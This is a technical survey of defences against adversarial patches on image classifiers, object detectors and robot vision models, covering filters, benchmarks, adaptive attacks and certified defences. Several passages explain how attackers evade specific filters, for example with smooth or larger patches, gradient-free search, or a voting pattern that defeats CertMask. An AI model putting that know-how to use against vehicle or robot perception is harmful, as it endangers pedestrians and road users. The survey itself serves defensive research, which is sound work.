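Many adversarial patches look like coloured noise, with values that jump from one pixel to the next. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and tones down the regions where it changes most. Lettering, leaves and railings also have sharp edges, so LGS can tone them down too.

Jedi uses *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are:

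$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the window's pixels with brightness $i$. A window of one colour scores 0, and one where all 256 brightness levels are equally common scores 8. Jedi marks the high-entropy windows, completes the mask with an *autoencoder* (a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it), and fills the masked area from its surroundings.

Zmask finds patches using the responses inside the detector's network. A small patch has to produce very strong responses to outweigh the rest of the object, so Zmask marks pixels whose responses are far above the level recorded on clean images.

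Other filters learn what patches look like from examples. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to label each pixel as patch or background, and then completes the patch's shape. NAPGuard trains an object detector to draw boxes around patches. Adyolo, which appears as AD-YOLO in the clothing tests, adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector already recognises. PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) needs no examples of patches. It looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and compress differently from them, then outlines those regions using Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.

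DIFFender and NutNet use generative models, which learn what natural images look like. NutNet's autoencoder learns to rebuild blocks of clean images and little else, so it rebuilds a patch poorly, and NutNet masks the patch. DIFFender uses a *diffusion model*, a kind of image generator, with one text prompt for locating the patch and another for restoring what it covered.

### A wavelet filter, step by step

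Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), the spectral filter from the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, marks areas of strong contrast at several scales. It uses a *wavelet transform*, which splits an image into a coarser copy and the detail that the copy leaves out.

1. **Convert to grey.** Each pixel becomes a brightness between 0 and 1.
2. **Measure contrast in 2 by 2 blocks.** For a block with $a$ and $b$ on top and $c$ and $d$ below, ASD computes

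$$A=\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad D_1=\frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad D_2=\frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad D_3=\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

$A$ carries the block's overall brightness, and the three $D$ values carry the differences between its rows, columns and diagonals. The block's score is $\sqrt{D_1^2+D_2^2+D_3^2}$. ASD averages each score with its neighbours and marks the block if the result exceeds 0.17. The $A$ values form a half-size image, and ASD repeats the same steps on it, so each block now covers 4 by 4 original pixels. Halving the image again extends the blocks to 8 by 8. The threshold doubles each time because $A$ is twice the average brightness. ASD then blurs every area it marked at any size. The detector runs on the unfiltered image and on versions filtered at one, two and three sizes, and ASD merges the boxes and drops duplicates.

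A plain wall scores 0. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels scores 1, so ASD blurs it. The same chequerboard in two similar greys, 0.45 and 0.55, scores 0.1, so ASD leaves it unblurred.

The repeated detection in step 6 helps keep the filter from hiding distant people. Someone far away may be only a few pixels wide, and the larger blocks then respond to the outline of the body and blur the whole person. But merging keeps any box that appears in any version, so if a patch makes the detector report a person who isn't there, the false box from the unfiltered image remains. The physical attacks in the study all hid people, so its results don't cover this case.

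An attacker who knows about ASD can use a low-contrast patch. Such patches cut AP50 to 58.8 when ASD was paired with an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD with a detector adversarially trained on faint noise, and AP50 then stayed at or above 88.0 under three kinds of adaptive attack.

They justify this pairing with a proof that small pixel changes produce small wavelet values, and conclude that an attacker who avoids ASD must use faint changes. The proof doesn't establish this, because large pixel changes can also produce small wavelet values. A large area of one flat colour has wavelet values of zero inside it, however much it differs from what it covers. The case for the pairing therefore rests on the experiments, which gave the following AP50 scores under adaptive attack.

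| Filter added to adversarially trained Faster R-CNN | Clean | AdvPatch (square) | AdvTshirt (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 |
| SAC | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.0 |
| Jedi | 91.2 | 72.0 | 30.2 |
| LGS | 95.0 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 82.1 | 36.8 |
| ASD | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 |

SAC brought no improvement, and every filter did much worse against the larger patch. ASD also helped against adversarial clothing, where filters on an ordinary detector had performed very poorly. It more than doubled AP50 on AdvTexture, to 70.1, and raised it by 15 points on AdvCaT, to 54.6.

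### The APDE benchmark

Published scores for filters are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, detectors and patch positions. Zheng and colleagues built a common test, the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE). They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, which gave 94,000 images. They tested nine filters and two certified detectors. The table gives the filters' AP50 for people, with the clean scores from Zheng and colleagues' supplement.

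| Filter | Clean | Mean under attack | Worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
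| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | over 1 s |

The best three filters are within a point of each other on average, but their worst cases differ by up to 15 points. They also differ in speed. A camera that records 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one, and only SAC kept up on the benchmark's hardware. NutNet came close, while PAD would fall 600 frames behind on a single image. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a lightweight filter for embedded devices, designed with this limit in mind.

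The worst cases in the table seem to cover only the eight attacks Zheng and colleagues ran on all 11 detectors. Against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch they tried on two detectors, SAC scored 4.2, below its listed minimum of 20.6. Against AdvTshirt, Adyolo scored 8.2.

Results also varied by detector, which the averages don't show. YOLOv7 was the hardest to attack, with a mean score of 65.1 under attack without a filter. NutNet lowered that score to 63.7 and the clean score from 95.6 to 87.2. A filter can therefore make a detector worse overall if the detector already resists attacks fairly well.

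Zheng and colleagues also tested patches that make a detector report a person where nobody stands. Here a low AP50 means that the detector isn't fooled. YOLOv2 scored 35.4 without a filter, 0.0 with PAD or NutNet and 1.0 with NAPGuard. Adyolo left the score at 35.1 because its added class did not stop the detector from labelling the patch as a person.

### Why accurate masks did not mean good protection

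NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than any other filter in the benchmark, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only moderately accurate. Against AdvPatch, the SAC and NutNet masks both had about 21% overlap with the true patches, but AP50 was 52.4 with SAC and 72.3 with NutNet.

The overlap score can be the same for two very different errors. Suppose a patch has 100 pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch and 300 pixels of wall has an overlap of 25%, and so does a mask that covers 25 pixels of the patch and nothing else. The large mask removes the attack, while the small one leaves three-quarters of the patch in place. Zheng and colleagues saw both patterns, with PAD masking large areas of background and SAC drawing small masks. They recommend judging a filter by how well the detector then finds the attacked object.

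That measure also misses some errors, since a filter can erase much of the scene without affecting the one class being scored. Jing and colleagues counted the images in which wrongly masked pixels exceeded a tenth of the correctly masked ones. Across three kinds of patch, these made up 95% to 99.7% of images for NutNet and 88% to 93% for PAD. Some of the masks covered faces and shop windows. In a car, the erased area could contain a traffic light or a child, so a developer should score every class that matters to the vehicle.

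Jing and colleagues also got a much worse result for NutNet than the benchmark did. On Faster R-CNN, NutNet scored below the unfiltered detector for eight of 11 patches, while PAD scored above it for all 11. Two of the study's authors also created PAD, so the result calls for some caution, but the gap suggests that NutNet's lead in APDE depends on the choice of patches.

Their own filter, SATED, uses a multimodal language model, which handles both images and text, to find things that don't belong in the scene. In tests on the same three patches, it made noticeable false masks in fewer than 5% of images. But it runs three large models on every image, so it is probably too slow for a moving car.

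### Natural-looking and unfamiliar patches

An attacker can use an image generator to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. Two of the benchmark's attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce pictures of dogs. They are weaker than noisy patches. An unfiltered detector had an AP50 of 73.5 against GNAP and 71.2 against DM-NAP, compared with 36.6 against T-SEA, a typical noisy patch. But most filters barely helped against them. NAPGuard, for example, raised AP50 by 42.6 points against T-SEA but only 2.8 against DM-NAP.

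Part of this difference arises because a weaker attack leaves less to recover. By a rough calculation that treats the average clean score of 92.7 as the ceiling, NAPGuard recovered about 76% of the loss from T-SEA and 13% of the loss from DM-NAP, while PAD recovered about 66% and 62%. Dog pictures are therefore a serious problem for some filters but a minor one for PAD, which was not trained on examples of patches.

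Researchers had thought filters missed natural-looking patches because these lack fine, high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency between natural-looking and noisy patches. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for how much two sets of images differ. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the noisy attacks were 57 to 75 apart from each other, while the natural-looking patches, which were pictures of dogs, were 149 to 173 away from them. The dog pictures were also further from clean photographs than the noisy patches were, so they did not escape detection by resembling ordinary scenes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that filters fail on patches unlike those they learned from.

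The distances alone are weak evidence, because a set of pictures of one dog will differ from almost any varied set. An exception in the data makes the explanation more convincing. TC-EGA, a noisy attack, produced unusual patches against YOLOv2, and NAPGuard scored only 47.5 on them, compared with 72.9 on T-SEA.

Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on the benchmark's more varied patches and tested each on seven attacks. AP50 rose by an average of 15.1 points, though much of that came from SAC's rise from 4.2 to 71.3 on AdvCloak. The median gain was 8.0. AdvCloak was not in the training set, so some of the benefit carried over to new patches, but Adyolo rose only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the same attack. More data can also hurt. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older and smaller collection, cut its score on AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9.

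Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested unfamiliar patches more strictly. They trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contained a patch, using features from standard image networks. When the test images carried the same patch as the training images, the best combination of features and classifier was right about 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best accuracy was 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on another, and image noise cut it by a further 5 to 6 points. Training on a single patch is a harsh condition, and these classifiers only flag an image rather than remove the patch. Still, the classifier that did best on familiar patches was among those whose accuracy fell most on new ones, so a team that chooses a filter by testing it on familiar patches may well pick the wrong one.

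### Printed patches

For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at three distances, five light levels and a range of angles. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP50 rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres. Filters did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, with scores 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light helped the filters and weakened the attacks.

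Filters that had done well on edited images generally did well here too, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It still found the patches, but it also masked people. PAD searches for regions that differ from their surroundings in content and texture, as a person standing in front of a wall does.

The test used only 18 frames per patch. The benchmark's patches target detectors without accounting for filters, so the results don't show how well a printed patch designed to evade a filter would work.

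### Filters under adaptive attack

Zheng and colleagues then tested attackers who knew which filter was running. SAC was easy to bypass, and an attacker could get past LGS by making the patch smooth. PAD was almost unaffected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, and the attacks on Zmask and Jedi largely failed.

The explanation given for the Zmask and Jedi results is that these filters measure something a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses it also weakens the patch. This is a good principle, but like adversarial training it has to be tested with a long search for attacks. *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) did this for smoothness and LGS. After ten rounds of search, an unprotected pedestrian detector scored 52.4 against smooth patches and 6.0 against ordinary ones, so smoothness seemed to ruin the attack. After 100 rounds the scores were 1.7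 and 0.0, so smooth patches were almost as effective as ordinary ones. Smoothing the patches also lowered the score with LGS from 73.3 to 58.5.

Larger patches also weaken some defenses. In the wavelet study, Jedi scored 72.0 against the square patch but 30.2 against the larger one, so high entropy is a weaker signal when the attacker has more area to use. In their 2025 clothing study, Zhang and colleagues found that FNC, which limits unusually strong responses inside the detector, stopped helping when the sides of an adaptive patch were made 50% longer.

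For PAD and DIFFender, Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness make it difficult to optimise a patch against them. This is a difficulty for the tester, and a real attacker may find a way round it. Adaptive attacks usually follow gradients through the filter. Zheng and colleagues could not do this with PAD, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings so that PAD might miss it. The failure of this indirect attack is only weak evidence that a better one would fail. An attacker could search by trial and error without gradients. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 trials would take about three and a half days on one computer, which is impractical for a benchmark of 11 detectors but feasible for someone with a single target.

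The evidence for DIFFender is no stronger. An attacker can run a random filter many times and average the gradients. For DIFFender, as for SAC, Zmask, Jedi and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attack from the defence's own developers. They also had to rebuild part of DIFFender's filter because the published code was incomplete. Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack on SATED had almost no effect, but the same doubt applies to its chain of three large models. Without tests against stronger attacks, the resistance of all three defences may be *gradient masking*, in which a defence blocks the usual search for an attack without removing the weakness.

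Chiang and colleagues took a more convincing approach, which is to train the filter against an attacker who can see it. Their method, APM, puts a small masking network $g$ with parameters $\xi$ in front of the detector $f$ and solves

$$\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p}\; L\big(f(x_p \odot g(x_p;\xi)),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $x_p$ is the image with patch $p$ on it. This is the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that the developer adjusts the mask. The attacker computes gradients through both networks, so the filter has no hidden parts.

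On pedestrians, where Chiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the detector, APM scored 90.1 after ten rounds of attack and 88.3 after 100. With adversarial training of the detector alone, the score fell from 90.1 to 48.6. APM took 24 milliseconds per image. When the patches differed in position, size or shape from those in training, APM's score fell from 88.6 to between 81.0 and 82.5. It also failed on some images with small people or overlapping patches.

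Even APM's nearly flat scores do not prove that it is robust. Once the mask has blacked out a patch, small changes to the patch no longer affect the detector, so the attacker's gradient almost vanishes. A thorough test would also include attacks on the mask itself and attacks that use no gradients.

### Suppressing a patch inside a robot's model

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, applied the idea of finding and removing a patch to the internal activity of *vision-language-action models*. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Horiba and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a feature that became active when an adversarial patch was in view. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads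 the model's internal activity and decides whether a patch is present. The defence then changes the activity $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h - g\,\lambda\, z\, d$$

where $d$ is the direction that represents the feature, $z$ is how active it is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The switch $g$ is 1 when the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise.

The switch was essential for preserving performance when there was no attack. Under those conditions, a model called π0.5 completed 54.4% of its simulated tasks without the defence and 54.6% with it, but only 35.2% when the correction was always on, so the feature evidently also helps with normal tasks. The probe detected the patch more than 81% of the time and raised a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

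The defence gave only slight protection, raising success from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared ten times during a task. In the other three combinations of model and attack, success rose by 1.0 to 2.4 points, which could be chance with 500 attempts per setting. On the second model, SmolVLA, the defence reduced success without an attack from 41.4% to 36.6%. The main tests switched the patch on and off, whereas a real sticker might stay in view throughout the task. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work.

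### Filters compared with certified detectors

Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. With one T-SEA patch, YOLOv3 had an AP50 of 32.2 unprotected, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD all scored between 86 and 88. With two patches, AP50 fell by only 0.3 points for ObjectSeeker and by 3.4 for NutNet. The benchmark includes no certified results for three patches, and ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

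The filters look clearly better on these figures, but the attacker made the patches without accounting for any defence. An adaptive attacker may be able to push a filter's score well below 86, but nobody knows how far. A certified detector's guarantee holds against any patch within its stated limits, including future ones, though a lower average score is one of the trade-offs.

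## Architectures that prove a limit on what a patch can do

Certified defences, unlike input filters, don't have to recognise a patch. Some limit how many internal features or votes a patch can affect, then check whether the rest are enough to determine the answer. Others mask each part of the image in turn, so that at least one masked version hides the whole patch.

Most of this work defends classifiers against a single square patch placed anywhere in the image. The standard test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels. The patch is usually 32 pixels wide and covers 2% of the image. On a 75-centimetre stop sign that fills the picture, the patch would be a sticker about 11 centimetres wide.

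### Small receptive fields

An image network typically computes a grid of local features and averages them to reach an answer. The *receptive field* of a feature is the region of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50 this region measures 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the picture, so one small patch can influence most of the features. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet picture made ResNet-50 misclassify it 99.9% of the time. The patches worked by producing a few extremely large feature values, which dominated the average.

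PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields. If each field is $r$ pixels wide, neighbouring fields lie $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the number of features that the patch can touch along each axis is at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

If receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart, a square patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most a 6-by-6 block of features in a 26-by-26 grid, or about 5% of them.

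Those few features could still dominate an average, so PatchGuard combines the features differently. For each class, it sets negative evidence to zero, finds the $w$ by $w$ window with the most evidence for that class, removes that window and adds up the remaining evidence. It then predicts the class with the highest total.

This rule limits the total evidence for every wrong class, however much the patch adds. Suppose the features outside the patch give a wrong class a total of $t$, and the patch adds $e$. PatchGuard removes the window with the most evidence, which must hold at least $e$, so the final total is at most $t$.

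The attacker can also weaken the correct class by erasing its evidence under the patch, and PatchGuard then removes a further window of genuine evidence. If the correct class has 100 units of evidence, the patch covers 12 and PatchGuard removes another 15, the remaining 73 still exceed the 40 that a wrong class has outside the patch. PatchGuard certifies the image if the correct class stays ahead in this comparison for every patch position and every wrong class.

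On a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a certified accuracy of 86.7% against a patch covering 2% of the image. With all 1,000 classes, these figures fell to 54.6% and 26.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 80%. Each PatchGuard feature is computed from a region only 17 pixels wide, which contains enough detail to distinguish a church from a fish but often too little to separate a thousand similar classes.

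### Voting with bands of the image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limited a patch's influence on votes rather than on features. Their classifier processes one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and each band votes for a class. If one band starts at every column, a patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m + s - 1$ bands of width $s$.

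An attacker who controls a band can take its vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if

$$n_1 \ge n_2 + 2(m + s - 1)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the leading class and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. (The lead has to be one vote larger if the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up.)

In an image 224 pixels wide with 19-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 bands, so the leading class needs a lead of 100. If the classifier labels 170 bands "stop sign" and 54 "speed limit", the lead is 116, and the worst possible patch still leaves "stop sign" ahead by 120 to 104. If the split is 160 to 64, the lead is only 96, and a patch might make "stop sign" lose by 110 to 114.

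Earlier smoothing methods kept a random selection of pixels. A 784-pixel image offers about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to keep 45 of them, so those methods had to estimate the vote from a sample, and their guarantees held only with high probability. An image has so few bands that the de-randomised method can count every vote, which makes its guarantee exact. It is called "de-randomised" because it doesn't need random sampling.

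The method's weaknesses are accuracy and speed. A band 19 pixels wide often shows too little of an object to identify it, and on ImageNet the method's clean accuracy was about 44% and its certified accuracy 14%. It also needs 224 predictions per image.

Vision transformers improved both speed and accuracy. A transformer divides the image into small squares called *tokens* and can skip the blanked ones, which saves most of the computation. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) did this and used only every tenth band, which leaves 23 votes per image. A small transformer then took twice as long as one pass through ResNet-50, and a larger one took five times as long. The most robust version had a clean accuracy of 73.2% and certified 38.2% of images against a 32-pixel patch.

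### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead removes the patch from the image without knowing where it is. Because it changes only the image, it works with any classifier, including the most accurate ones.

It needs a *covering* set of masks, in which every possible patch lies wholly inside at least one mask. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions per axis, the stride $s$ between masks and their width $m$ are

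$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions along each axis, the stride is $\lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and the mask width is $32 + 33 - 1 = 64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and the last one ends at the image edge. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so any 32-pixel patch fits entirely inside at least one mask. Six positions on each axis give 36 masks, which form 630 distinct pairs.

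The procedure has two rounds.

1. **Apply each mask alone.** If all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
2. **Test the dissenters.** Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, and add every other mask to it in turn. If all these two-mask predictions match the dissenter's label, return that label.
3. **Fall back on the majority.** If no dissenter passes, return the majority label from the first round.

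If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 predictions in all, then no patch of the assumed size can change PatchCleanser's answer. The proof relies on the mask that hides the patch completely, because the attacked image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The procedure can end in three ways, and none can give a wrong label.

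- **All first-round predictions agree.** The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so the agreed label is correct.
- **A dissenter passes.** A wrong dissenter cannot pass, because adding the mask that hides the patch brings back the correct label and breaks the agreement.
- **The majority wins.** If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would be a dissenter. Every second mask would confirm its label, and the procedure would have stopped there.

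This argument holds whatever the attacker knows, so developers don't need to run adaptive attacks within the stated limits. They can only run the check on a test set, because it requires the correct labels. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how well the system will resist attacks in general, but guarantees nothing about any particular image the system processes in use.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%. No search for a patch can push accuracy below the certified level, and testing with attacks gives some idea of how conservative that bound is. On a set of 1,000 images, certified accuracy was 63.6%. A fairly weak attack lowered accuracy on those images to 77.2%, and a longer search over more patch positions lowered it to 69.9%.

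Certified accuracy varies widely between objects. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of images of screens. Accuracy tends to be lower for small objects because a mask can cover them entirely. Training with masks helps a great deal, as Saxena and colleagues found with traffic signs. On photographs of house numbers, where one mask can cover a digit, it raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%.

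### The running cost

PatchCleanser usually makes 36 predictions on a clean image, plus a few more to settle disagreements. This took 672 milliseconds per image on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. That is about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer took, and long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel nine metres.

Fewer masks make the defence faster, but each mask then has to be larger. With two positions per axis there are four masks, each 128 pixels wide and covering a third of the image. This cut the time per image to 79 milliseconds and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, to 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. On that hardware, even this version is too slow for a camera that records 20 frames a second. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some of the frames, or spreading the masks over several graphics cards.

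An attacker could also slow PatchCleanser down with a patch that makes many first-round predictions disagree. The second round could then have to work through most of the 630 mask pairs, which would take around ten seconds at the transformer's normal speed. The paper describes an alternative second round that compares masks with different labels one pair at a time. This version needs at most about 35 extra predictions and has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

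An older defence called Minority Reports stops after one round of masking. It answers if all masked predictions agree and raises an alarm if they don't. This is easier to certify, and it reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% in the same tests. However, it guarantees only that an attack will not pass unnoticed. An attacker can make it raise an alarm on every image, which is tolerable if a person can take over but a serious problem otherwise.

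### Trading accuracy for speed

Defenses with small receptive fields are fast because the part of the network that takes the most computation runs only once, while double masking is accurate because the classifier can use the whole image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by splitting a network at a chosen layer. The layers before the split have small receptive fields and run once, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. Double masking then hides blocks of features instead of pixels, and only the layers after the split run again for each mask.

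In an ordinary transformer, every token exchanges information with every other, so one corrupted token can affect them all in one layer. PatchCURE lets tokens exchange information only within small groups until the split. If the split comes at the very end, the repeated part is little more than one linear layer, so repeating it dozens of times adds almost nothing to the running time.

Xiang and colleagues compiled a comparison of most of the main methods on ImageNet. All certified figures are for one 32-pixel patch anywhere in the image, and the speeds are for one Nvidia RTX A4000 card.

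| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B transformer) | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| Smoothed transformer, fastest | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| Smoothed transformer, most robust | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
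| PatchCURE, split at the end | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split halfway | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 |

(PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its own paper, where the models had extra training data.)

The fastest PatchCURE runs at almost the speed of the undefended transformer and certifies far more images than PatchGuard. It loses about five points of clean accuracy, and 17 points of certified accuracy compared with the slowest version. Larger patches also hurt it more than the other versions, because it groups tokens into long strips and a patch corrupts every strip it touches.

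In the best row, PatchCURE labels about 82 of every 100 clean photographs correctly, and about 62 of these have a guarantee. The other 20 or so may or may not withstand an attack. These results are on ImageNet, which is a demanding test because it has 1,000 classes. PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images on a ten-class dataset, and a traffic-sign classifier has a few dozen classes, which is closer to ten than to 1,000.

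### Covering every patch several times

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures from a single round of masks, with a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch. Its layout hides every possible patch under at least $k$ different masks, with $k = 6$ in the main tests. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

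Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that the voting rule then finds the correct label. The six masks that hide the patch give the correct label, but the attacker can influence all the other predictions. If the attacker's pattern leaves one of these predictions correct and changes the rest to the same wrong label, the correct label appears seven times, so the rule for exactly six no longer applies and the wrong majority wins.

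The 75.5% and PatchCleanser's 62.1% therefore aren't directly comparable. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports achieved for detecting attacks, which suggests it may measure something nearer to detection than to recovery.

Lyu and colleagues point out that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks, so it isn't necessarily faster. For a 32-pixel patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and the paper's formula gives $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ of them, each requiring a prediction. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks and needs at most 666 predictions.

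### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

A system in use has no correct label and no assurance that the image is clean. It could use the classifier's own answer in place of the label, and certify an image if every two-mask prediction matches the unmasked one. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that this check can never certify an image if a patch has changed the classifier's answer and the clean version was certified. The mask that hides the patch brings back the original answer, so the masked and unmasked predictions differ.

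MRCert solves the problem by using up to four masks at once.

1. If the unmasked label stays the same under every pair of masks, MRCert returns it. It adds a certificate if the label also stays the same under every set of three.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that label. It adds a certificate if the label of some single mask survives any three more.
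3. Otherwise, it makes the same attempt starting from two masks. If that fails too, it returns the unmasked answer. Neither result comes with a certificate.

If MRCert certifies an image, changing any one patch-sized region of it would not change the output. If the image already carries a patch, the clean version differs from it in only one such region, so the certificate covers that version too. The output is therefore the same as it would have been without the patch.

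Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with a 16-pixel patch. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures on which the attack fooled the underlying classifier, while PatchCURE certified none of them. With a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's rate was 24.8%.

PatchCURE could not indicate which of its answers to trust, but it recovered the correct label more often than MRCert. With the smaller patch, it was correct on 67.6% of the patched pictures, compared with 62.4% for MRCert. With the larger patch, the figures were 62.2% and 49.0%.

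Voting with bands can also certify a patched image, since counting votes requires no label. The next table includes VOT, a transformer version of this method. The table's last column gives the share of all clean test images that would keep both the correct label and a certificate after any attack with one patch of the stated size.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Still certified after any attack (%) |
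|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy is 6 to 14 points below PatchCURE's because its extra guarantee requires a label to stay the same under more masks. It is also slow, taking 34 hours on one Nvidia 3090 to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. For now it seems better suited to checking stored images than to use in a self-driving car.

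### Extending the proofs to object detectors

Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they have to find an unknown number of objects, some only a few pixels wide, and a mask that covers a patch can also cover an object. The two certified detectors in the benchmark described earlier both scored below the best filters, and their guarantees are narrower than a certified classifier's.

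DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector beside a robust classifier of the PatchGuard type. The classifier slides across the image and marks the places where it finds evidence of an object. If it marks a place where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the detector draws a box where the classifier finds nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so its results on clean images stay close to those of the ordinary detector. For a certified object, DetectorGuard guarantees that a patch meant to hide it will either fail or trigger the alarm. The alarm may not locate the hidden object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car.

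ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image and makes two masked versions for each line, each with one side blanked out. If the line misses the patch, one of the two versions contains no patch. An ordinary detector processes every version, and ObjectSeeker merges the resulting boxes. The masks don't depend on the patch's size, but developers still have to specify a range of patches when they certify an object.

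For a certified object, ObjectSeeker guarantees at least one box of the correct class that overlaps the object by more than a chosen threshold. The guarantee doesn't depend on raising an alarm. But the box may come from a version of the image that shows only part of the object, so with a low threshold, a box around half a pedestrian would satisfy the guarantee.

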